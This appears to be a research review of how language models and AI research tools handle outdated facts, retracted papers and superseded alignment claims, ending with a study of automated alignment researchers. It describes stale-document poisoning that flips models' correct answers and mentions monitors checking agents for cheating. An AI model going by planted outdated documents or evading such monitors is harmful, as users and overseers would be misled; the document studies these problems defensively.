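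A developer could easily miss this, because the models still averaged 72–78% on these questions with the notes removed. On mathematics problems, however, training with perfect notes reduced accuracy without notes to 32–41%, compared with 81–87% for models whose notes had been right only half the time. The models given perfect notes seem to have learned to read the note instead of doing the mathematics, much as happened with the artificial grammars.

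The experiments used fine-tuned models that picked letters, so the exact figures won't carry over to an assistant that reads papers, but the habit of trusting marks might. An assistant trained on thousands of documents with perfectly accurate marks could later retrieve an early copy of the post on natural latents, which says that its theorem holds. If someone has marked that copy "current" by mistake, the assistant may not check the proof. Including some wrong marks in training would give it a reason to check, but would also weaken the effect that makes marks useful, and nobody knows the right balance.

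### What a "superseded" mark would need

A developer would have to mark most of the text that repeats the old claim, not just the paper that introduced it. In the invented collection of 100 passages from the discussion of dates, 70 give the outdated answer A and 30 give the corrected answer B. If the developer marks half of the 70, the unmarked text still has 35 passages for A and 30 for B, so A remains the best prediction there, at 54%. B becomes the better prediction only once more than 40 of the 70 are marked, and the developer would first need a way to find them.

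As with dates, the share of documents that are labelled matters because a user's question resembles unlabelled text. Marking only superseded text could therefore have an advantage over adding web addresses. Every document has an address, so MeCo needs a final stage without them. If only superseded text is marked, the absence of a mark is evidence that a text isn't superseded, and the model already trains on plenty of unmarked text. MeCo's final stage would do harm here, because it would repeat the old claims without their marks and put A back at 70%. It would be better to keep the marks until the end of training or to leave the marked documents out of the final stage. This argument is based on the training loss, though, and the artificial grammar experiments show that models don't always draw the desired inference from a short prompt.

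The model also needs evidence that marked claims are wrong. In the experiment with aliases, this evidence came from five training questions about each of roughly 1,000 people per tag. Alignment research has far fewer well-documented corrections. Moreover, the model in the experiment was learning which definitions helped it predict other text, which isn't quite the same as learning which were true. A superseded claim repeated in 70 passages is very useful for predicting those passages. If most of them are unmarked, the model could learn that marked documents are especially useful, the opposite of what the developer wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can also look consistent because so many people repeat them.

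A developer could get more examples by using the same mark in other fields, such as on retracted medical papers, and adding questions whose answers follow the corrected version. The model would then have to apply what it learned about the mark in medicine to alignment. In the alias experiment, the model generalized to new people, but the definitions and questions about them were of the same kinds as in training. It is not known whether the model would also generalize to a new subject.

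Writing the mark in plain English is not enough either. In one variation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the tags with "is" and "isn't". The model was better at naming the people in the "is" statements than those in the "isn't" statements, but no better at answering questions about their lives, such as which country they lived in. For an alignment claim, this would be like a model knowing which theorem had been withdrawn but not which research plans depend on it.

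A mark that warns against relying on a claim should also give the replacement, so that the model has another answer to give. Ideally, both should be in the same passage, so that the model doesn't have to connect two documents that appear far apart in training. Word order probably matters too. The tags had no effect when the person's name came before the alias, because a model that learns "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". Users will mostly ask about the old claim, since that is the one they have heard of, so the note should begin with the old claim and end with the new one: "The 9ε bound for resampling under the Kullback–Leibler divergence is false; Lorell proved a different bound, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence."

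## What models say about outdated facts and retracted papers without searching

The experiments on dates and labels used models that researchers had trained themselves. People who use a research assistant get a finished model and usually can't inspect its training text, so they have to question the model to find out whether it repeats superseded claims. Researchers have tested models this way on office holders, retracted papers, medical advice, law and software, but apparently not on alignment research. In nearly all of these tests, the model had to answer without a search engine.

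### A newer fact that the model knows but doesn't prefer

When a model names a company's previous chief executive, it may never have learned about the successor. It may also have learned about both people and still favour the older answer. The difference matters in practice, because a missing fact has to come from somewhere else, while a better question may be enough to bring out a fact the model already has. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, use the term Parametric Temporal Conflict for cases where both facts are in the model's parameters, or weights, and the older one wins. For a question q, an old answer and a new answer, they define it by two conditions:

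P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

Here c is a cue about time, such as "As of 2022". In practice, a case counted if the new answer came out ahead by any margin with the cue added.

Their test covers 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, from the public database Wikidata. The offices are head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Software accepted a change only if the successor's term began within 60 days of the end of the predecessor's, and the predecessor had served at least 180 days, long enough for people to write about them. Each change became two questions, one undated ("Who is the head coach of …?") and one with a date in the successor's term ("As of 2022, who was …?").

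The team tested four base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned into chatbots. On the undated questions, each model gave the old name a higher probability than the new one in 53–54% of cases. Most of these cases probably reflect missing information rather than a conflict between old and new information. Many of the offices are obscure, and a model whose training data mentioned neither person will still give one name a slightly higher probability than the other. Guessing would produce 50%. The figure also includes cases where a model learned about the predecessor but its training data never mentioned the successor.

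To remove those cases, the team kept a record only if the model gave the new name a probability of at least about 5% per token when the question was dated. This filter left very different numbers of records:

| Model | Records kept | Conflicts among them | Conflicts resolved by a short date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78.2% |
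| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66.1% | 10.3% | 80.5% |

For Llama, that is 596 conflicts, or roughly one in eight of the records where it preferred the old name. The models that have learned more of the new facts also have more conflicts, which makes sense because a conflict can only occur when the model has learned the new fact. But the models differ in training data and cut-off date as well as size, so the table doesn't show that size causes conflicts.

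The filtered rates depend on the threshold the team chose. Llama's rate is 13.9% with the strictest threshold they tried and 8.7% with the loosest. The definition of a conflict is also narrow. It excludes cases where a model passes the filter but still prefers the old name when the question includes a date, even though a user would get an outdated answer.

The last column of the table is less impressive than it looks. Hossain and colleagues put a short date, such as "In 2022:", before the undated question, and the models gave the new name in 61–81% of the conflicts. They had selected only conflicts where a longer dated question had already worked, so the shorter wording failed in between a fifth and two fifths of them. Telling the models to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked in only 15–42% of cases. Base models follow instructions poorly, and a modern assistant would probably do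 better.

There is separate evidence that the new fact was in the model. When the team copied one layer's activations from the dated question into the same layer for the undated question, the model's preferred answer flipped in 72–85% of cases.

An assistant could use this knowledge if it could tell which questions need a date. The team trained a classifier to detect conflicts from the model's activations and tested it on organisations and countries it hadn't seen. Given one question with a conflict and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly 47–66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the team's main threshold, it caught 3–23% of the conflicts. A fixed list of problem questions wouldn't help much either, because only six of the 1,287 records that produced a conflict in at least one model did so in all four.

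Adding a date to a question, like dating the training text, is more likely to help with the AI Futures Project's forecasts than with the natural latents theorem. The filter also suggests that conflict may not be the main problem for alignment, because even for public offices, these models failed to show they knew the new fact in a third to nearly three quarters of cases. A correction that appears in one forum post is probably missing from a model's memory more often than that.

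The models were also small, and the team compared the probabilities they assigned to two supplied names. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text without a name, and no method reliably got them to produce the new name.

### Telling a model what year it is

Many developers put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's question. The Stanford study *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested whether this changes what a model treats as the present. In the verb-tense test, the researchers gave the model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied current year. They also asked the models what year it was.

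The current year a model gives and the year its verb tenses imply come from different stages of training. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2, an open model, gave different years depending on the prompt. Afterwards it consistently gave 2023, the most common year in its fine-tuning examples. When researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, a 1-billion-parameter version gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

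A date in the system prompt had much the same effect. The researchers fine-tuned the small model with such a prompt and then tested it on every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Larger models didn't consistently do better. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters always stated the given year, but its verb tenses matched for only 1% of the years. The version with 27 billion parameters matched for 53%.

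Most of those target years are far from any that a developer would want. The small model's implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could not match 1950. It shifted to 2029 when the prompt gave that year, but only to 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a prompt can move a model forward by the year or two between the end of its training data and its use.

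Verb tense isn't factual knowledge either, and in the office-holder test, attaching a date to the question did change the models' factual answers. A general notice about today's date may have less effect. An assistant told that it is December 2026 might state the date correctly and still describe Anthropic's interpretability team as it was in 2024. Nobody has measured this for research claims, but comparing the two ways of giving the date would take little work.

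### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Retraction makes a cleaner test than most corrections because the journal's notice settles the paper's status. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each one had been retracted. To give the models the best chance, he chose articles that had attracted a lot of attention in the news and on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

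Of the 161 retracted articles, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). All three models recognised the same 14 articles, which wasn't luck, because independent guesses at those rates would agree on about half an article on average. But all three missed the same 125 articles.

When a model wrongly said an article had not been retracted, it often explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction. It seems to have looked for a notice in the prompt instead of relying on memory. Even correct answers had unreliable details. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma alleged fabricated data, while the journal's notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. A user who gets a correct "retracted" from memory still has to find the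 notice to learn what was wrong.

The models rarely reported that valid articles had been retracted. Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full texts, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times and correctly reported no retraction 48,977 times, although about half of the queries produced no usable answer.

This collection accidentally included three retracted articles, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. The models recognised them in eight of nine attempts. Three articles are very few, but something similar happened in an earlier study by Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*. Two of the abstracts they gave GPT-4o mini were retraction notices, and the model scored those articles at about 1, while most others got between 3 and 4. Together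 with Gracia's test of labelled passages, this suggests that models make good use of a notice when it is in the text they are given. They mostly can't connect a paper with a notice from their training data.

The training data may often contain no retraction notice for a model to connect to the paper. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a widely used collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted ones, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Missing notices can't fully explain Thelwall's results, since the articles he studied were in the news, but less famous papers wouldn't have had that coverage.

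The main part of the 2025 study used 217 prominent articles, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or subject to other concerns. Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of each article 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles had an average score between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The training cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the articles first drew serious concerns after it. Since the prompt was about quality, the model might have been able to identify some retractions that it didn't mention. In the 2026 test, which used different models and asked about retractions directly, the models could rarely report one.

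The same team took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive, and only 1% called a claim false. For example, the model answered that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, though the only fossil is a forgery and the article was retracted in 2012. Not every positive answer was an error, because a claim can be true even if the study behind it was bad. The answers consistently expressed doubt about only five claims, all related to health and three of them about COVID-19. So a correction can affect the model's answers if enough people repeat it or if the developer trains the model to be careful about the subject, but few alignment corrections are repeated that widely or covered by such training.

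A test of chatbots found many more valid papers wrongly flagged as retracted than Thelwall did. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reported in October 2025 that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and 50 were his valid papers. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

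Thelwall's prompts left out the authors' names, while Metze's list made it easy for the chatbots to judge papers by their author. That may explain much of the difference, though some of the chatbots, such as Copilot, can also search the web. If the names do matter, the effect could be unfair to alignment researchers who correct themselves in public, because an assistant that associates an author with a failed theorem might treat the author's other results, including correct ones, as unreliable.

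Retraction is in some ways the easiest case for a model, because the notice is formal, public and uses standard words. Alignment posts rarely have such a notice, so it would be surprising if models remembered corrections to them much better than retractions. But corrections to alignment posts often include an explanation or, like Lorell's, a replacement, which gives a model more to learn from than the word "retracted" does.

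A model might also notice that a paper is wrong without remembering any correction. Thelwall tested this by asking his three models whether the MDPI articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal it assessed, and GPT OSS in 58–95%, depending on the journal. Warnings this common are useless for identifying flawed papers. Current models are much better at mathematics than the ones he tested, and one might find the flaw in the natural latents theorem unaided. It would be harder to tell from a paper alone that nobody has managed to replicate its experiment.

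### Outdated answers and guesses

A guess can easily pass for an outdated belief, as with the 53% in the office-holder test, and other tests have the same problem. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used reviews by Cochrane, which combines the evidence on medical questions and updates its reviews as new studies appear. They found 512 questions on which a later review reached a different verdict. In 2011, for instance, there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 there was some evidence that they do.

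Vladika and colleagues had eight models answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" to questions that named no year. This is one of the few tests of how models answer undated scientific questions. Between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the old verdict, while random guessing would match it a third of the time. Six of the models scored slightly better against the old verdicts than the new ones, and the other two scored better against the new. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge. Their figures fit that conclusion, but would also fit models that mostly don't know the answer.

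Gracia got a similar result with law. He wrote 59 questions on passages of EU law that contained serious errors until an official correction, and put them to five models with between 7 and 235 billion parameters. In 57% of the answers, the models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. When they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time, with no visible difference between small and large models. Only one of the 295 answers was some form of "I don't know".

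Those answers don't necessarily come from uncorrected copies in the training data. Gracia also tested a language model trained on legal texts, including a collection full of the errors. It preferred the erroneous passage in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model it was built from. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would prefer the errors more often.

A better design includes wrong answers that were never official advice, to show how often a model picks a wrong answer of any kind. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built 721 questions from medical guidelines that a newer version had replaced. Each question describes a patient, names the guideline and its year, and offers the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible invented ones and "I don't know". These are some of the results:

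| Model | Current | Old | Both invented options together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 picked the old recommendation about ten times as often as either invented one, so its mistakes were mostly not random. The stronger models chose the invented options far less often than the weaker models did, but all four models chose the old recommendation 13–18 percentage points more often than a single invented option. This gap was about as large in GPT-5 as in a model with 4 billion parameters. Plausibility may explain part of the gap, since experts once endorsed the old advice and nobody ever endorsed the invented options.

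Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the old recommendation correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been. This looks like the reverse of the office-holder problem, since the models can give the new answer but not the old one. The questions may be partly responsible, because a language model wrote each patient's case with the current recommendation as the best answer. Changing only the year left in many details that matter for the newer rule. For example, one case gives a Korean woman's waist measurement, her diabetes and a body mass index just under 25, and she has obesity under the 2024 guideline but not the 2022 one.

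The team also tested whether models know when the advice changed. They gave each model an old and a new statement and asked whether it agreed with each one as of every year from 2000 to 2026. A model answering perfectly would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the guidelines and was inconsistent for 78%. The test is strict, but it measures whether a model knows how a claim has changed over time, which an alignment assistant needs to know.

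Guidelines resemble alignment claims more closely than facts about office holders do, because guidelines change when evidence changes. Changes to guidelines are still more clear-cut, because one organisation issues and dates both the old and new versions, and alignment has few bodies with that authority. GPT-5 is also well over a year old, and the questions named the year, so the table can't show how a current assistant would answer an undated question about alignment.

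### Old methods in the user's own text

Users often give a research assistant a draft or some code to continue, and outdated material in it can affect the answer. Software is a good place to test this, because the makers of a code library announce when a function is deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, and usually name a replacement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. They found real code that used the old or new functions and cut it off just before the relevant line, which gave them 28,125 unfinished pieces of code for seven models to complete.

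Every model Wang and colleagues tested sometimes suggested deprecated functions. The rate differed significantly between prompts taken from code that originally used the old function and prompts taken from code that used the new one, although no prompt included the function itself. They attribute this difference to the surrounding code, and the overall problem to old uses in the training data and to models having no information about deprecation when they answer.

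In one of their examples, the machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. A model that had learned only about the 2019 change would replace one outdated function with another. The same could happen with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, where a model might replace the 2025 dates with those from early 2026.

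The models in this study are old, ranging from 350 million parameters to GPT-3.5, so its rates are weak evidence about current coding agents. The problem persists, though, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) gives the same explanation, that training data mix old and new uses. For an alignment assistant, the finding about context is more useful. A researcher who hasn't heard that a method failed will write a proposal in that method's terms, and a model influenced by the proposal may continue in the same way. An expert who already uses the new terms would be less likely to see the mistake, and a test made up only of direct questions would miss this effect.

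### Adapting these tests to alignment

A test for alignment could combine the best parts of these designs. Each superseded claim would have an undated question, with the current claim, the old one and some plausible claims that nobody has made as answer choices. A separate question, such as "What did Gillen and Harwood find?", would distinguish a conflict in Hossain's sense from a correction the model never learned.

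The test would also need claims that still hold. Gracia's test had no control questions about passages that nobody had corrected, so it can't show whether the models do worse on corrected law than on law in general. In alignment, controls would also show whether an assistant had learned to call every old result outdated. Kokotajlo's correct predictions from 2021 would be suitable controls.

Scoring would have to account for each model's training period. If a model's training data end in September 2026, they don't include the AI Futures Project's November revision, so the best answer it can give is the August forecast with its date. The same answer would be a mistake from a model trained on the revision. Developers don't always publish exact cut-off dates, so the safest claims for a first test are those whose corrections are at least a year older than the model.

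## Research tools and automated researchers that search the literature

Nearly all of those tests made the models answer from memory. Most assistants can now search the web and read a correction posted the day before, so outdated training data sometimes doesn't matter. But the assistant has to run a search, and a model that is confident in an outdated claim may answer without one. The search then has to find the correction as well as the original, the software has to pass on whatever marks the original as outdated, and the model has to use the newer text rather than the original.

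### Free tools and retracted papers

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, May 2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and other doctors at the Medical University of Graz asked nine free AI tools about 15 retracted articles. Ten of the articles were the most cited on Retraction Watch's list, and the other five were the latest retractions as of May 23, 2025. Six of the tools were general assistants, and three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) were products for researchers.

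The five questions follow the order in which someone new to a topic might ask them. The team first asked for an overview of publications on the article's keywords, then for relevant articles on the topic, and then for a summary of the article, which they identified by title and authors. The last two questions were whether the article had been retracted and why. The team asked each question twice, and two researchers marked each answer right or wrong. They counted vague wording such as "heavily criticized" as wrong.

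| Tool | All five answers right (of 15 articles) | Article in the overview with no warning (of 15) | Mark changed when asked again (of 75 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

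Labenbacher and colleagues conclude that no free tool can reliably detect or flag retracted work, and that researchers still have to check sources themselves. The research products did worst. The team suggests that some of them search fixed databases that aren't regularly updated with new retractions, but couldn't confirm the cause. It also tested OpenEvidence, a medical tool for health professionals, on the articles within its field. OpenEvidence gave good overviews but was poor at identifying retracted articles, so a tool can keep retracted papers out of its summaries and still fail to warn a user who asks about one.

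Getting all five answers right is a strict standard, and a tool may leave an article out of an overview only because its search missed the article. Thirteen of the 15 articles are medical. The team tested only free versions, between June and September 2025, and these products have changed a great deal since. The study is good evidence that search had not solved the problem in 2025, but weaker evidence about the best paid assistants now.

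*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems that do science on how they handle such papers:

R = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all works cited as support).

The score doesn't penalise a system for discussing a retraction as history, which an alignment assistant would often need to do. Retractions are so rare that a system citing widely might score about 0.998 without checking anything, so the test is informative only on contested topics. An alignment version would likewise need questions about claims that someone has corrected, since an average over the whole field would hide the failures.

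### Two papers followed through the tools

The table doesn't show where the warnings got lost. Small case tests by Aaron Tay, who writes about academic search tools, are more helpful. He used one retracted paper at a time, so his results show how a tool can fail but not how often.

The first paper was a well-known 2020 study of mentorship in academic collaborations, whose retraction was widely discussed. Tay turned its title into a question and put it to eight tools. Elicit, AI2 Scholar QA and the "Deep Research" modes that search the whole web all reported the retraction. Scite's assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised the study without mentioning the retraction.

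The second test in Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* used a paper that its journal had quietly retracted in June 2021, after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. Only a Retraction Watch post and one brief comment elsewhere discussed the retraction. AI2 Scholar QA, which had passed the first test, cited the paper with no warning. Tay thinks it had passed the first test by picking up what other papers said about that study, and no other paper mentioned this retraction. Undermind, which had failed the first test, passed this one because its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. OpenAI's and Gemini's Deep Research modes found the Retraction Watch post.

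Scite's search engine had correctly labelled the first paper as retracted, but its assistant's summary of the paper left out the retraction. A label in the index therefore isn't enough if the software drops it before the model writes the answer. The data are available, since Gracia found that OpenAlex, an open index of research, flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in a random sample. He also found that 212 of them had citations from works published a year or more after the retraction. He couldn't establish how those works used the papers, but a tool that relies only on later papers to identify retractions depends on their authors having noticed them.

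Tay also uploaded PDFs of the retracted paper to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM. All three summarised it without a warning, even when the publisher had stamped "RETRACTED" across the pages, and mentioned the stamp only if he asked. These models date from 2025, but people still upload old copies of papers, and most copies have no stamp.

Corrections in alignment usually resemble quiet retractions, which no index flags and few people discuss elsewhere. The natural latents theorem is a more hopeful case because Lorell's correction repeats most of the faulty post's title. A web search for the theorem therefore has a good chance of returning both posts, though the model still has to choose between them.

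### When search finds both versions

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how an outdated passage affects answers when the current passage is also in the prompt. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, found sentences whose facts had changed, and wrote questions that each had a current answer and an outdated one. The prompt gave the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions perfectly when given the current passage and two irrelevant ones, but only 83% when given the current passage and one outdated one.

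The order of the passages affected how well the models answered. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions perfectly when the newer passage came first and 75% when the older one did. Qwen 2.5 7B did better when the newer passage came last, answering 70% perfectly compared with 42% when it came first. Sorting search results by date could therefore help one model and make another much less accurate.

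Ouyang's team also tested whether the models could identify which passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B identified both the outdated passage and the current one, 4% of its answers were wrong or misleading, compared with 36% when it identified only the outdated one. So identifying a claim as outdated doesn't help much if the model hasn't also identified what replaced it.

Search can also return only the old document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 official changes of position in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They gave each model one outdated document per question and counted only questions it had first answered correctly from memory. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama changed to a wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen 37%. With an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66%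 and 75%. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. When the document was current, the models followed it 97–100% of the time.

Search fixes a model's outdated memory when it finds the current text, but it can also replace a correct memory with an outdated document. This counts against the claim that search makes old training data harmless.

For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and varied only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the advice was either still valid or already replaced. The models hardly adjusted their answers. But when the prompt also gave the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Forum posts are dated, but almost none include the date their claims stopped holding.

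The newest study suggests that the best models have become much better at this. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), models received two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of its last edit and a "collection date" on which software had supposedly fetched it. In one pair, the older version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one listed him with the Boston Bruins. The collection date doesn't indicate which version is newer, so changing it shouldn't affect the answer.

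When the team swapped two collection dates a day apart, so that the older version had the date named in the question, the five open models' accuracy fell by 37.6 to 51.4 points. Qwen 2.5 72B dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a repeat on fewer pages, telling the models not to select by collection date hardly helped. On those pages, the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 changed by at most 2.3 points. At their highest effort setting, these two models could answer only about 22% and 8% of the questions from memory, respectively, so they were mostly using the supplied text.

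Part of the reason may be that both models reason before they answer, since turning reasoning on in Qwen3.5 cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. Anyone who quotes the 2025 figures for Llama as a description of today's leading assistants is probably repeating a superseded claim.

Still, this conflict was fairly easy to resolve because the two texts were versions of one page, each had an edit time, and the question included a date. In alignment research, a correction may have a different author, use different terms and appear on a different site from the original claim, and there may be no indication that it concerns the same claim.

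The kind of source might matter too. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, with an invented source for each. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Repeating a fact from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

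Neither fact in these pairs was older than the other. But if models treat research the same way, both tendencies could favour superseded claims. The old claim may be in a published paper and the correction in a pseudonymous comment. A search may also return five pages that repeat the old claim and one that corrects it.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found in *The SMeL Test* that models could rank sources sensibly when asked but still copied from the worst ones. When the only relevant document was something like fan fiction, every model tested repeated its claims more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. The models did far better when a reliable source contradicted the bad one, and reasoning models did best.

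The main danger for a current assistant is probably that its search never finds the correction. A user who hasn't heard of the correction will phrase the question in the old claim's terms, and the search will favour pages that use those terms. The software may also drop a correction that appears only in a comment.

### Four librarians and five researchers

The clearest public account of automated researchers that search the literature is from August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each run dealt with one failure in one small open model, and went like this:

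1. Four "librarian" agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, search the web in parallel. One covers general safety training, one covers methods for this particular failure, one covers its causes and measurement, and one covers recent related work.
2. For each method they find, they write an entry in a shared survey. It explains the idea, when it should and shouldn't help, and how to reproduce it step by step. They read the existing entries first to avoid duplicates.
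3. Five researcher agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results. Each does a fresh web search, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one.
4. The agent writes a short paper about the method before it has any results, with at least five references. Monitors check the code against the rules and against the paper.
5. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the result and posts it for all five to see.
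6. The agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has tried. This continues for up to 48 hours or until progress stops.

On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks, so a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero overall.

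For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

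In a test on flattery, removing the shared literature review reduced the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%, whereas removing internet access during the research made no detectable difference. Each figure is from a single run, so neither is firm, but they suggest that the agents got more from the review than from their own later searches.

The review, as described, doesn't include checking whether later work has overturned results cited in the survey. The librarians' instructions cover duplicates, and the monitors look for cheating and for mismatches between paper and code. Some features would help incidentally, such as having a librarian look for problems with the usual measurements and letting agents add entries during a run. The paper's sample entry, added by a researcher agent, draws on work from 2025 and 2026, so the survey did include recent research.

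### Old ideas and outdated ones

The agents relied heavily on established methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a paper from 2023. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. When Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea for fixing the same failure, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

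In extra runs on flattery and power-seeking, Chen and colleagues pushed the agents towards less familiar ideas by letting them train a method only if another model judged it novel enough. The best methods from these runs scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from the ordinary runs. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

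The agents' preference for established methods is not evidence of outdated beliefs. The 2023 approach to flattery is old, but the agents' versions of it worked. A model might reuse an idea because it is still the best one available, because it takes little effort to try, or because the model can't come up with anything better. When preference optimisation scored higher on two of the failures, Chen's agents switched to it, which one wouldn't expect if they were held back by an old view. Showing that a model has an outdated belief would require an idea that later work had overturned, a correction that the model could have found, and a plan that relied on the idea anyway.

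However, an up-to-date account of the literature matters more when a system mostly builds on published ideas.

### One mistake in the shared survey

Chen and colleagues didn't test what happens when the survey contains a superseded claim, so what follows is an inference from the design. Suppose a librarian finds a paper reporting that some method fails on small models but misses a later paper showing that the experiment had a bug. The other librarians see that the survey already covers the method and move on. All five researchers then read the entry.

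Researchers who share one literature survey are more likely to all miss the same correction than researchers who search separately. Suppose a literature search misses a given correction 20% of the time. Five researchers searching independently would all miss it 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the time. If all five rely on one survey, they would all miss it 20% of the time. Chen's agents also search the web themselves. If each of those searches had an independent 50% chance of finding the correction, all five would miss it 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.6%, of the time. But the agents are copies of one model and have just read the same entry, so they will tend to search for the same things and miss the same things. The true figure could be anywhere between 0.6% and 20%.

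The harm depends on the kind of claim. If the survey wrongly recommends a method, an agent tries it, gets a poor score and posts the result, and the team loses about an hour. The system is good at correcting such errors, probably better than most human groups. But if the survey wrongly says that a method fails, nobody tries it, so no experiment exposes the mistake. The final result may still look excellent, because the team can't see how much better the untried method would have done.

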